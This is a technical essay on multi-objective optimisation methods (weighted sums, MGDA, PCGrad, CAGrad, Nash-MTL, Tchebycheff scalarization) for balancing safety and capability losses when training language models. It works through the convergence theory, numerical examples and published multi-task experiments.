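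An adaptive step size can leave the direction unchanged. In *Objective-Function Free Multi-Objective Optimization*, De Santis, Eichfelder and Porcelli (2026) divide MGDA's vector by a single number that grows with the lengths of the vectors computed so far. They prove the usual 1/√T rate without needing to know C, but only for exact gradients, and they study noisy gradients only in numerical experiments. A developer who used this method would also give up Adam's separate scaling of each parameter.

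### From training prompts to new ones

Even a run that reaches a stationary point for the training losses may not be at one for new prompts. Chen, Fernando and colleagues (2024), in *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning*, write the relationship as

gap on new data = gap on training data + generalisation error

where the new data come from the same source as the training data. They study MoDo, a form of MGDA with double sampling that changes its weights gradually, by steps of size γ. Setting γ to zero gives a fixed weighted sum, and a large γ gives something close to MGDA. For non-convex losses, n training examples, T steps and a learning rate η, they bound the gap on new data by a constant times

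1/√(ηT) + √η + √γ + √(T/n)

The first three terms bound the training gap, and the last bounds the generalisation error. Training for longer reduces the first term but increases the last. A small γ reduces the training gap, but the weights adapt too slowly to follow MGDA's conflict-avoiding direction. They approach that direction only if γ is much larger than η. Optimisation, generalisation and conflict avoidance therefore form a three-way tradeoff.

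With the best settings, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/6), and a fixed weighted sum achieves the same rate. If the updates must also approach MGDA's direction, the rate in the analysis slows to n^(−1/10), so halving the bound takes 1,024 times as much data instead of 64 times.

This is discouraging for a safety loss trained on few prompts. The n^(−1/6) rate requires the number of steps T to grow as n^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that means about 100 steps for 1,000 prompts, with a couple of prompts per step, so training would stop well before completing one pass. Fine-tuning often makes several passes, as InstructGPT's supervised stage did. The proof bounds the influence of any one example by the probability that training ever draws it. After a full pass that probability is 1, so the bound on the generalisation error no longer shrinks as the dataset grows, although the model may still generalise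 well.

The worst case is memorisation, where a model might learn to give a few hundred example refusals a probability of nearly 1. The safety gradient on those prompts is then close to zero, so MGDA stalls as Le and Ta described. The safety loss and its gradient could both still be large on a harmful request with different wording.

The theorem also assumes that every example has a loss for every objective, but safety and capability data often come from separate sets. If there are 500 safety prompts and a million capability examples, the smaller set presumably limits the guarantee. The guarantee for new data doesn't cover prompts that an attacker writes to be unlike anything in training.

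Chen, Fernando and colleagues checked the tradeoff by training a small network on three losses to classify handwritten digits, and used test images to estimate the gap on new data. More steps reduced the training gap but increased the generalisation error. A larger γ brought the updates closer to MGDA's direction but increased the gap on both training and test data. These trends match the theory, but the three losses measured error on the same task in different ways and probably conflicted much less than safety and capability can.

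More recent work partly solves this problem. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization*, prove that stationarity on a sample carries over to the whole population as the sample grows, and give a bound for finite samples when the parameters stay in a bounded region. Other analyses, including *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026), still cover only the training set. Even stationarity on new data would be weaker than being on the frontier for that data. *Learning Pareto manifolds in high dimensions* (2025) notes that little work establishes how well existing methods recover that frontier, and that the known proofs require plenty of labelled data.

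### What survives

For mini-batch training, the theorems guarantee only that, with enough steps, some weighted average of the training losses' gradients becomes small, on average over the random batches. This holds for MGDA if the developer averages the weights or uses independent batches, chooses suitable step sizes, and applies the resulting direction without Adam's rescaling. A run that uses unmodified MGDA with Adam and passes repeatedly over a few hundred safety prompts doesn't meet these conditions. It may still end near a Pareto stationary point of its training losses, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

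## Which point on the frontier does each method choose?

A Pareto-stationarity guarantee covers a set of stationary points. The one that training reaches depends on the update rule, the units of the losses and the starting model. The weighted sum, MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL are five such update rules. Each combines the safety gradient s and the capability gradient c into a direction d, then updates the parameters by θ ← θ − ηd. To first order, this lowers the safety loss by η(s·d) and the capability loss by η(c·d). If either dot product is negative, the corresponding loss rises.

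### One step under five rules

For example, the safety gradient s = (4, 0) and the capability gradient c = (−1, 1) conflict because their dot product is −4. For these gradients, all five rules step along some weighted average λs + (1 − λ)c. Both losses fall if the safety weight λ is between 0.20 and 0.33.

In a weighted sum, the developer fixes λ in advance, which sets the exchange rate between the two losses. Equal weights allow the capability loss to rise by 1 whenever the safety loss falls by more than 1. Here, the plain sum with equal weights is (3, 1) and the dot products are 12 and −2, so safety improves quickly and capability gets worse.

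MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the two gradients. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, applied it to deep networks, partly to avoid a compute-heavy search over weights. MGDA's formula for two losses gives λ = 6/26 ≈ 0.23 here. The direction is about (0.15, 0.77), and its dot product with each gradient is 0.62. The two dot products are equal because MGDA makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible for a step of a given length. Whenever the gradients conflict, MGDA lowers both losses by the same amount.

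PCGrad, from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

s′ = s − (s·c / ‖c‖²) c
c′ = c − (s·c / ‖s‖²) s
d = s′ + c′

Here s′ is (2, 2), c′ is (0, 1) and d is (2, 3), and the dot products of d with the two original gradients are 8 and 1. If the gradients don't conflict, PCGrad uses their plain sum. The projections leave most of a long gradient's influence intact, so the compromise favours the loss with the longer gradient. Yu and colleagues were concerned about conflict only when the gradients also have very different lengths and the losses curve sharply, because a plain step then helps one loss less and harms the other more than the gradients predict.

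CAGrad starts from the average gradient g₀ = (s + c)/2 and searches nearby for the direction with the best worst-case gain:

maximise over d: min(s·d, c·d), subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ r‖g₀‖

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows that r = 0 gives the plain average and a very large r gives MGDA's direction. With r = 0.5, d is (0.94, 1.06) and the dot products are 3.76 and 0.12. With r below about 0.45, capability would still get worse.

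Nash-MTL comes from bargaining theory. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, treat each loss as a player whose payoff is its first-order gain:

maximise over d: log(s·d) + log(c·d), subject to a limit on ‖d‖

The solution, up to its length, is d = as + bc, where a = 1/(s·d) and b = 1/(c·d). In this example, d = (0.54, 1.31), which gives s·d = 2.16 and c·d = 0.77. The compromise is proportional, so doubling the progress on one loss makes up for halving it on the other.

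| Rule | Direction d | Safety weight λ | s·d | c·d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | (3, 1) | 0.50 | 12 | −2 |
| CAGrad, r = 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | 0.32 | 3.76 | 0.12 |
| PCGrad | (2, 3) | 0.29 | 8 | 1 |
| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 0.26 | 2.16 | 0.77 |
| MGDA | (0.15, 0.77) | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Hu and colleagues treat three of these rules as maximising a power mean of the gains, minus a penalty for long steps, with a different exponent for each rule. An exponent of 1 gives equal weights, an exponent approaching 0 gives Nash-MTL, and an exponent approaching minus infinity gives MGDA. Lowering the exponent gives more influence to the loss that would improve least.

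### Multiplying a loss by ten

The units of a loss are often arbitrary. Summing −log p over a 200-token response instead of averaging it makes the loss 200 times as large, although the model is the same. If the safety loss is multiplied by ten, its gradient becomes (40, 0) and MGDA's direction changes to about (0.02, 0.98). Since the rules produce directions of different lengths, the next table gives the progress per unit step, always in the original units.

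| Rule | Safety before | Capability before | Safety after | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.79 | −0.63 | 4.00 | −0.97 |
| CAGrad, r = 0.5 | 2.66 | 0.08 | 3.45 | −0.36 |
| PCGrad | 2.22 | 0.28 | 2.76 | 0.03 |
| Nash-MTL | 1.53 | 0.54 | 1.53 | 0.54 |
| MGDA | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

Multiplying the safety loss by ten cuts MGDA's safety progress from 0.78 to 0.10, because MGDA gives both losses equal gains and a gain in the rescaled safety loss is worth a tenth as much in the original units. A developer who rescaled the loss this way to make safety count for more would make it count for less. The larger loss does gain influence under equal weights, CAGrad and PCGrad, and CAGrad's step now makes capability worse. Navon and colleagues illustrated the same difference between methods with two losses of very different scale and five starting points. Equal weights,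 PCGrad and CAGrad mostly ended at solutions that favoured the loss with the larger gradient, while MGDA tended to favour the loss with the smaller one.

Nash-MTL's direction doesn't change at all. When a gradient becomes ten times as long, the formula gives it a tenth of the weight.

### What normalising fixes

Other rules can get the same protection if the developer first divides each gradient by its length. In the example, the gradients become (1, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71), whatever the units. With two losses, all five rules then step in the same direction, which bisects the angle between the gradients. The shortest average of two equally long vectors is their midpoint, PCGrad's two projections mirror each other, and the plain average already gives both losses equal gains, so CAGrad leaves its direction unchanged. Nash-MTL steps in this direction even without the division. For one safety loss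 and one capability loss, the rules therefore differ in direction only because they treat the lengths of the gradients differently.

Normalising gradients also removes the effect of nonlinear changes to a loss that preserve its ranking of models. Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, give the example of raising a positive loss to the fourth power. Such a transformation changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so the unit gradient stays the same. The simplest form of their proposed method adds up the unit gradients. They note that the classical Nash solution is unaffected only by changes of scale and origin. This is true when the bargain is over the losses themselves, but Nash-MTL applies the solution to gradients, so these nonlinear transformations don't affect an exact Nash-MTL step either.

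However, normalising doesn't settle how much safety should count, because weighting the two unit gradients equally is itself a choice of tradeoff. Normalising may also amplify noise. If a model is near the optimum of its capability loss, the mini-batch gradient of that loss is mostly noise, and normalising gives it as much influence as a strong safety gradient.

MGDA's gradients can also be normalised in several ways. LibMTL, a software library for multi-task learning, offers four settings and by default leaves the gradients unnormalised. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues report in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) that Sener and Koltun's own code rescales each gradient using both its length and the current value of its loss. The units of the loss then matter again. MGDA still converges to a Pareto stationary point after this rescaling, so a developer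 can't use the guarantee to choose between the settings.

Balanced steps don't guarantee a balanced result either. Murthy and colleagues show that IMTL-G, which is designed to make equal progress along each task's unit gradient, can end at a Pareto optimal point that heavily favours one task, even when the losses are simple and convex.

### Where training starts

Dropping u from the two-valley example leaves a model with one parameter, w. Its safety loss is (w − 1)² and its capability loss is (w + 1)². The gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w + 1), and every w from −1 to 1 is Pareto optimal.

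At w = 3, the safety gradient is 4 and the capability gradient is 8. Their shortest weighted average is the safety gradient alone, so exact MGDA with small steps follows it to w = 1, where it is zero. The safety loss there is 0 and the capability loss is 4. From w = −3, MGDA follows the capability gradient to w = −1, where the safety loss is 4 and the capability loss is 0. If it starts between −1 and 1, MGDA doesn't move, as in the two-valley example. Two runs that differ only in their starting point can therefore finish at opposite ends of the frontier.

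Gradient descent on a weighted sum ends at w = 2λ − 1 from any starting point, so equal weights lead to w = 0, where both losses are 1. CAGrad with r below 1 also ends there, because Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss, and this example has only one. CAGrad's search for a better worst-case gain changes the path it takes, but the equal weights in g₀ determine where it ends. In a neural network the average loss has many stationary points, so a different path could end at a different one.

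PCGrad and Nash-MTL can't converge to w = 0 in this way. Between −1 and 1, every move raises one of the losses, so a rule that avoids such moves has to stop. Yu and colleagues' theorem allows for this, because it guarantees only that PCGrad, on two convex losses, converges either to the minimum of their sum or to a point where the gradients have exactly opposite directions. They expected mini-batch noise to make exact opposition unlikely in practice.

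Liu and colleagues ran several optimisers from five starting points on a difficult two-parameter example. MGDA and PCGrad always reached the Pareto optimal set, but stopped at different places on it. Ordinary descent on the average loss got stuck in two of the five runs, jumping between the walls of a steep valley. A multi-objective optimiser can therefore help reach the frontier even if it gives no control over which point it reaches.

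### Safety training from a capable model

Developers usually begin safety training with a model that is already capable. Suppose its capability loss is only 0.01 above the lowest value reachable nearby. The update rule of exact MGDA implies that, while the gradients conflict, small steps lower both losses by equal amounts. Those steps can therefore lower the safety loss by only about 0.01. If the gradients agree, the safety loss may fall faster, but only over the short distance to the capability optimum.

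The steps are also tiny. Making the capability gradient in the first example 100 times shorter, (−0.01, 0.01), reduces MGDA's safety progress at the same learning rate from 0.62 to about 0.0001. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) proposes a method that keeps improving the secondary objectives when the first objective has a small gradient. The implemented version loses this advantage when the first objective's gradient is exactly zero.

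Real training runs would probably move further. A mini-batch gradient is rarely zero, even if the gradient over the whole dataset is. Adam rescales the step, and normalising can turn a tiny capability gradient into a full-length one. Averaged weights that start out equal make the method behave like a weighted sum for a while. These departures from exact MGDA allow more movement, but they can also weaken its protection against increases in the capability loss. A run may also move further without weakening that protection, because the capability loss used in fine-tuning may cover data the model has not trained on, and the starting model may be well short of the optimum for that loss.

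Désidéri introduced MGDA for engineering designs that do not start at the optimum of one "primary" discipline. For designs that do, the research report *Multiple-Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA)* describes an earlier method, which divides the design variables between two players in a game to improve the secondary discipline while harming the primary one as little as possible. MGDA is a preliminary phase that improves all the criteria until the design reaches the Pareto set, where the designer can stop or continue with the game. For a model at its capability optimum, following this procedure would mean skipping MGDA and accepting some alignment tax.

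### Fairness rules and stated preferences

Each of these methods involves choosing a tradeoff. With a weighted sum, the developer can see that choice in the weights, at least once the units are fixed. With exact MGDA, the tradeoff depends on the units and the starting model, which the developer may have picked for unrelated reasons.

Supporters of multi-objective optimisers can reply that an explicit fairness rule is easier to defend than weights set by hand. Sener and Koltun observe that when two models are each better at a different task, comparing them requires knowing how important the tasks are, and that this information is usually missing. A developer may settle on a weight of 0.7 only because it gave good benchmark scores.

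Nash-MTL can be defended from four axioms. The agreed direction must not be dominated by another, must not depend on the order of the players, must stay the same when unchosen options are removed, and must not depend on the units of the payoffs. Nash proved that only one solution to a bargaining problem satisfies all four. Navon and colleagues concede that the last axiom is the least natural for training, but argue that without it one long gradient can dominate the update. The solution is also proportionally fair, meaning that if we switch to any other allowed step, the players' percentage changes add up to less than zero. In the example, switching to MGDA's direction would reduce safety progress by 49% and increase capability progress by only 45%.

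This is an advantage because a critic can say which axiom is wrong. A developer who thinks safety should come first would probably reject the second, because it treats safety and capability equally. If the players can't agree, the parameters stay as they are, which protects the starting model's capability as much as its safety. The axioms also apply to each small step, and fair steps don't necessarily produce a fair final model.

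A developer can instead state the preference explicitly. *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game* (2023) drops the assumption of equal standing and multiplies each player's logarithm by a chosen weight. With weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for capability, the progress per unit step in the example is 2.30 for safety and 0.24 for capability, compared with 1.53 and 0.54 under equal standing. Both losses still fall. But the weights matter only while both losses can fall, so in the one-parameter model this method would also stop as soon as the parameter was between −1 and 1.

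To choose a point on the frontier, a method must be able to move along it, which means letting one loss rise. CAGrad could do this if the developer replaced g₀ with the gradient of a preferred weighted sum, which Liu and colleagues mention but leave for future work. Chen and colleagues describe several methods designed to choose a point. Pareto multi-task learning (PMTL) keeps the pair of losses inside a chosen sector, and exact Pareto optimal search (EPO) aims for a chosen ratio between them. Others use Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimises the larger of the two weighted losses. *ParetoM³* (2026), a preference-guided method, can warm up with ordinary gradient descent on the equally weighted sum.

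The same preference weights can lead different methods to different points. In the one-parameter model, a weighted sum with 0.8 on safety ends at w = 0.6, where the safety loss is 0.16 and the capability loss is 2.56. Tchebycheff scalarization with the same weights makes 0.8 × safety loss equal to 0.2 × capability loss and ends at w = 0.33, where the losses are 0.44 and 1.78. Changing the units of either loss would change both results.

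Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bilevel Learning*, combine this scalarization with MGDA. They don't expect a developer to know the right weights beforehand, and the frontier may not contain a point with the preferred ratio of losses. They recommend running the method with many preferences and letting the decision-maker choose among the resulting models.

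## Can a weighted sum reach every point on the frontier?

Training on a weighted sum with many different weights can cover the frontier only if every point on it is best for some choice of weights. This condition doesn't always hold, which is the strongest theoretical argument for using another method.

Suppose that only three models are attainable, and that w is the weight on safety:

| Model | Safety | Capability | Weighted sum | Larger shortfall from (1, 1) |
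|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 1 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Safe | 1 | 0 | w | 1 |

The middle model is Pareto optimal because neither of the other models dominates it. But either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so for any weights, one of the outer models has a higher weighted sum than the middle one.

If we plot capability against safety, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and w sets its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding this line outwards to the last attainable point it touches. Here that point is always an outer model, because the middle model lies below the segment joining the two outer ones. If the middle model had scored (0.6, 0.6), maximising the sum would have selected it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

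When the attainable models form a continuous curve, a weighted sum misses the stretches that curve inwards. Chen and colleagues note that if the whole frontier curves inwards, a weighted sum reaches only the two ends. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) therefore calls weighted sums problematic when nobody knows the frontier's shape in advance.

### Minimising the worst shortfall

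Tchebycheff scalarization can reach inward-curving stretches. When higher scores are better, the developer picks an ideal point, such as the best attainable score on each objective, and minimises

max( w × safety shortfall, (1 − w) × capability shortfall )

where each shortfall is the distance from the ideal score. In the example the ideal point is (1, 1). With equal weights the value is 0.3 for the middle model and 0.5 for the other two, so this method selects the middle model. Points with the same value form a right-angled corner, which can reach into a dent that a straight line passes over.

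*Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) restates the theorem that a model is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when, for some choice of weights, no other model scores better on the Tchebycheff measure. If every other model scores worse with those weights, the model is Pareto optimal.

The drawback is that the gradient changes abruptly where the two terms are equal, which is usually where the solution lies. For convex losses, getting within ε of the optimum can take on the order of 1/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε for a smooth function. Lin and colleagues therefore minimise a smooth approximation,

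μ log( exp(a/μ) + exp(b/μ) )

where a and b are the two weighted shortfalls and μ is a small positive number. With μ = 0.1, the middle model still wins, at 0.37 against 0.50. With μ = 1 it loses narrowly, at 0.99 against 0.97. A large μ blends the two shortfalls, so the method behaves much like a weighted sum again.

*Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses Tchebycheff scalarization to improve the software around an AI agent, points out that the method has an advantage over a weighted sum only when the objectives trade off. On one benchmark, the last generation of the search contained a version that was best on both objectives, so the frontier was a single point that a weighted sum could also find.

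### When tasks compete for a narrow network

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) showed that a weighted sum can miss frontier points even in a network with no nonlinear parts. The network predicts k quantities from the same input, one for each task. A shared layer turns the input into q numbers, and each task multiplies those numbers by its own coefficients and adds up the results. The loss is the squared error.

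If q is at least k, the shared layer can represent every task's best prediction at once. All the losses then reach their minimum together, so the frontier is a single point, and minimising a weighted sum with any positive weights reaches it. If q is smaller than k, improving one task's predictions can make another's worse. Hu, Xian and colleagues analysed the two extremes of this case, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

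In both cases the attainable losses form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, or four for three tasks. A frontier point can lie in a crease where two surfaces cross. A weighted sum can select such a point only if a flat plane touches both surfaces there without cutting through either, which is impossible if the surfaces slope differently at that point.

Consider the best predictions for each task on its own. For q = 1, a weighted sum reaches the whole frontier if we can flip the signs of some tasks' predictions so that no two tasks correlate negatively. Flipping is harmless because a task can reverse the signs of its own coefficients. For q = k − 1, a similar sign condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of these predictions' dot products. Both conditions are sufficient and, under mild technical assumptions, also necessary.

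With two tasks, one flip is always enough, so in this model a weighted sum of one safety loss and one capability loss covers the whole frontier. With three tasks, each flip reverses two of the three correlations, so if an odd number of them are negative, no series of flips can remove all the negative ones. When the predictions are random, the chance that the condition holds falls very quickly as the number of tasks grows. A developer with separate losses for harmful requests, privacy and accuracy would already have three tasks.

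Hu, Xian and colleagues tested the theory on three torque-prediction tasks from a robotics dataset that violate the condition, using q = 1. They computed the exact optimum for 100,000 random sets of weights, so poor training can't explain the results. The solutions clustered near the corners and along parts of the edges of the frontier, where the model does well on only one or two tasks. MGDA and a faster variant found more balanced solutions in the middle, where the weighted sums had found none.

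This is good evidence that multi-objective optimisers can stop where a weighted sum can't, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers ran MGDA to convergence to guarantee Pareto optimality, but in a non-convex model like this one, convergence guarantees only stationarity. They also ran each method from 300 random starts and, to make the plot clearer, discarded solutions with an error above 1 on any task, which is the error a model would have on standardised data if it always predicted the average. Only 198 MGDA solutions and 240 from the variant remained.

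The proposed remedy for the weighted sum is to train two networks with different loss weights and, for each input, use the first with probability t and the second otherwise. The expected losses are then weighted averages of the two networks' losses, which fills in any dent in the frontier. In the three-model example, choosing between the outer models with equal probability gives expected losses of (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the middle model. In the robotics experiment, randomised networks also filled the gap in the middle and dominated the MGDA solutions.

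The analysis covers only linear networks whose tasks share the same inputs, and its finding about width doesn't directly apply to language models. Each task in the study has its own output, so a wider network can satisfy them all. A language model gives one response to a prompt, so it can't both refuse and comply, however wide it is.

### Why response probabilities help

In reinforcement learning, every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of the expected rewards, provided that the numbers of states and actions are finite and that every policy is available. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and it uses the same probabilities whenever it returns to that state. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the expected rewards of all such policies form a convex set, meaning that it contains the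 whole segment between any two of its points. Earlier work had shown this only for lotteries between policies.

We can treat a language model's prompt as the state and its whole response as the action. The expected reward is then the sum of each response's probability times its reward. If we average two models' response probabilities, we also average their expected rewards. A single language model could in principle produce those averaged probabilities without choosing randomly between two networks.

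For losses of the form −log p, averaging two models' probabilities gives a lower loss than the average of their losses. If one model gives a reference refusal a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses average 1.20. A single model that gives it the average probability, 0.5, has a loss of 0.69. The KL penalty in RLHF is convex in the probabilities, so averaging them helps there too.

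Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) use this argument in *Panacea* to prove that a weighted sum can recover the whole frontier for a language model. They assume that the model can represent every distribution of responses, and that training finds the best model for each choice of weights in the sum. They call both assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first is a strong one for fine-tuning. They trained small adapters, which add relatively few parameters to a frozen model. Those parameters affect every prompt at once, so training may be able to reach two models but not the model with their averaged probabilities. Their measured frontiers did curve outwards, but where they trained with a weighted sum, this is weak evidence that the whole frontier does, because a weighted sum finds only the outward-curving stretches.

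Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, arguing that fixed weights fail for language models because rewards are a non-convex function of the parameters. But non-convex losses don't imply a dented frontier. In the earlier two-valley example, the ridge between the valleys makes both losses non-convex. The optimiser can fail to find the minimum by ending in the wrong valley, but every point on the frontier still minimises a weighted sum.

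*ConstrainedSQL* (2025), on training language models to write database queries, includes a theorem that helps bound how deep the dents can be when the model represents most response distributions but not all. It concerns maximising one reward while keeping others above set thresholds. In the three-model example, if safety must be at least 0.4, the best attainable capability is 0.4. The segment between the outer models passes through 0.6 at that level of safety, so the dent is 0.2 deep. The theorem bounds this kind of gap by how far the model's policies fall short of covering all policies. If they cover all policies, the gap is zero, even though the problem is non-convex in the parameters. This is reassuring for large, flexible models, but a developer can't use the theorem to find out how far a particular model or adapter falls short.

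### What an average hides about safety

Randomising improves both average scores in the three-model example, but a developer should hesitate to use it. Suppose the safety score is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and that the safe model refuses them all while the capable model refuses none. If the developer tosses a coin to choose the model for each request, someone who makes the same harmful request five times has a 97% chance of getting help at least once. If the developer tosses once per user, half the users get a model with no safeguards. The middle model has a lower safety score, 40%, but may be harder to misuse. If it refuses the same harmful requests every time, repeating them won't help.

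A single model with averaged probabilities has the same weakness, since its responses are distributed as if one of the original models were picked at random each time. It is attainable under the convexity theorem because the theorem is only about expected rewards.

An average can also let very safe responses make up for dangerous ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". A method that limits the average harm score still left about a third of the responses in each batch unsafe at the end of fine-tuning. The paper's alternative replaces negative harm scores with zero before averaging, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. It left only a few unsafe responses per batch.

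The corrected score is still an average over responses, so the convexity argument still applies. A developer can therefore fix this problem by changing the safety score and keep using a weighted sum. But the argument no longer applies if the developer judges a mixture by its less safe component. The coin toss then scores 0 on safety, and the middle model is Pareto optimal again, but a weighted sum cannot reach it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that strict worst-case rules, which enforce a limit on every possible response, make optimisation brittle.

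### Finding the right weights

Even if every frontier point has weights that select it, those weights may be hard to find. Lu, Herman and Yu show that almost all weights select a corner of the attainable set. In the three-model example with mixtures allowed, w = 0.49 selects the capable model and w = 0.51 selects the safe one. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two has the same weighted sum, so training could end at any of them.

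Training can also adjust the weight automatically. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the Lagrangian method, which raises the weight on safety while the model misses its safety target and lowers it otherwise. In the example, the weight could swing around 0.5 while the model alternated between the two extremes. The average over training would meet the target, but the final model might not. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* similarly objects that this approach guarantees safety only on average.

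Lu, Herman and Yu solve the corner problem by adding a term that rewards randomness in the policy. Each set of weights then has a single best point, and that point moves smoothly as the weights change. The KL penalty in RLHF can do the same. Suppose the starting model gives a safe response half the time and a capable one otherwise, with rewards of w and 1 − w. In the ideal solution, the probability of the safe response is σ((2w − 1)/β), where β is the KL coefficient:

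| Weight on safety | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | over 99.9% | 73% | 52% |
| 0.60 | over 99.9% | 88% | 55% |
| 1.00 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 73% |

With a small β, a tiny change in the weight moves the model from one end of the frontier to the other. With β = 1, the weight is easy to tune, but no weight makes more than 73% of responses safe. Lu, Herman and Yu found a similar tradeoff with a simulated hopping robot, where a stronger randomness term made training steadier but the strongest setting lowered final performance.

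Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, object that the guarantees of Lu, Herman and Yu depend on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. In Lu and Jiang's language-model experiments, weighted-sum training often improved the easier objectives while a harder one got worse.

Multi-objective optimisers can stop on an inward-curving stretch of the frontier, because every frontier point is Pareto stationary, but they may have no way to choose where on it they stop. For example, a model might have one parameter v, a safety loss of 1 − exp(−(v − 1)²) and a capability loss of 1 − exp(−(v + 1)²). Every v from −1 to 1 is then Pareto optimal. At v = 0 both losses are 0.63, and the gradient of their equally weighted sum is zero. But the sum has a local maximum there, at 1.26, and falls to 0.98 near v = ±0.96, so even a tiny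 change in v sends gradient descent on the sum towards one end.

As in the earlier one-parameter model, MGDA doesn't move if it starts between −1 and 1, so it ends at v = 0 only if it begins there. Small steps on the Tchebycheff objective with equal weights lead to v = 0 from any starting point in that range. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats exploring the set of stationary points as a problem in its own right and uses Tchebycheff weights to do it.

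## Do gradient-surgery methods beat a weighted sum in multi-task learning?

In multi-task experiments, multi-objective optimisers often beat a weighted sum with equal weights, but they rarely beat one with well-chosen weights by much. Papers tend to conflate these two comparisons, which explains much of their apparent disagreement.

The case for the optimisers began in 2018, when Sener and Koltun wrote that minimising a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete, "which is rarely the case". The theory doesn't support this, because a weighted sum can reach every point of a frontier that curves outwards, however much the tasks compete. But training with a weighted sum could still go worse in practice, and a series of papers reported that new optimisers outperformed uniform weighting. In 2022 two research groups reran the comparisons with more careful tuning.

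### Equal weights with ordinary regularisation

Kurin and colleagues compared uniform weighting with MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL (IMTL-G plus a rescaling of the losses) and GradDrop, which randomly deletes gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. They gave every method the usual protections against overfitting, including early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that did best on held-out data, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On the larger datasets, they also tuned a penalty on large parameters separately for each method.

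The networks had to classify two overlapping digits, detect 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities (the CelebA dataset), or label each pixel of a street scene and estimate its depth (Cityscapes). An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Method | Digits, accuracy (10 runs) | Faces, accuracy (3 runs) | Faces, minutes per epoch | Street scenes, pixel accuracy | Street scenes, depth error |
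|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weighting | 94.8% | 90.9% | 5 | 92.0% | 0.0130 |
| MGDA | 94.8% | 90.2% | 12 | 91.9% | 0.0142 |
| PCGrad | 94.8% | 90.9% | 169 | 92.0% | 0.0129 |
| IMTL | 94.9% | 90.9% | 6 | 91.6% | 0.0128 |
| GradDrop | 93.5% | 91.0% | 5 | 91.9% | 0.0129 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error. The clearest are that one optimiser, MGDA, was less accurate on faces and worse at estimating depth. PCGrad was about 35 times slower than uniform weighting on faces because it computed a full gradient for each of the 40 tasks, while the other optimisers used an approximation that takes less compute. On the street scenes, which had only two tasks, PCGrad was 30% slower.

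For each street-scene measure, the researchers used the epoch with the best validation score, so a method's pixel accuracy and depth error may come from different versions of the network. They did this for every method, but no single model necessarily achieved all the scores in a row of the table.

They also trained a simulated robot arm on 10 or 50 tasks, such as opening a door. No optimiser did significantly better than uniform weighting, and IMTL crashed in every run. With 50 tasks, uniform weighting took about 15 hours per run, while MGDA, PCGrad and GradDrop each took more than a week. Uniform weighting had done much worse on these tasks in the original PCGrad paper. Kurin and colleagues say this was probably because nobody had rescaled the rewards to a common size, though rescaling is itself a way of setting weights.

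### Optimisers as regularisers

Kurin and colleagues suggest that the optimisers' earlier gains came partly from regularisation (reducing overfitting), which techniques that need less compute can also provide. They tested this on the faces by removing dropout and the penalty on large parameters. Uniform weighting then began to overfit sooner than the optimisers did. When they restored the penalty for uniform weighting alone, its validation curve resembled those of the optimisers, and even early stopping alone made it competitive. Without regularisation, uniform weighting and most of the optimisers quickly brought every training loss close to its minimum. The training losses therefore barely had to be traded off, and the difficulty was in doing well on new faces.

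One of the two mechanisms they propose is that MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, even if the total loss could still fall, which has much the same effect as early stopping. Consistent with this, the gradient of the total loss late in training on the face images was largest for MGDA and IMTL. If this is right, some of the optimisers' good test scores come from the same loose stopping condition that makes the convergence guarantee weak.

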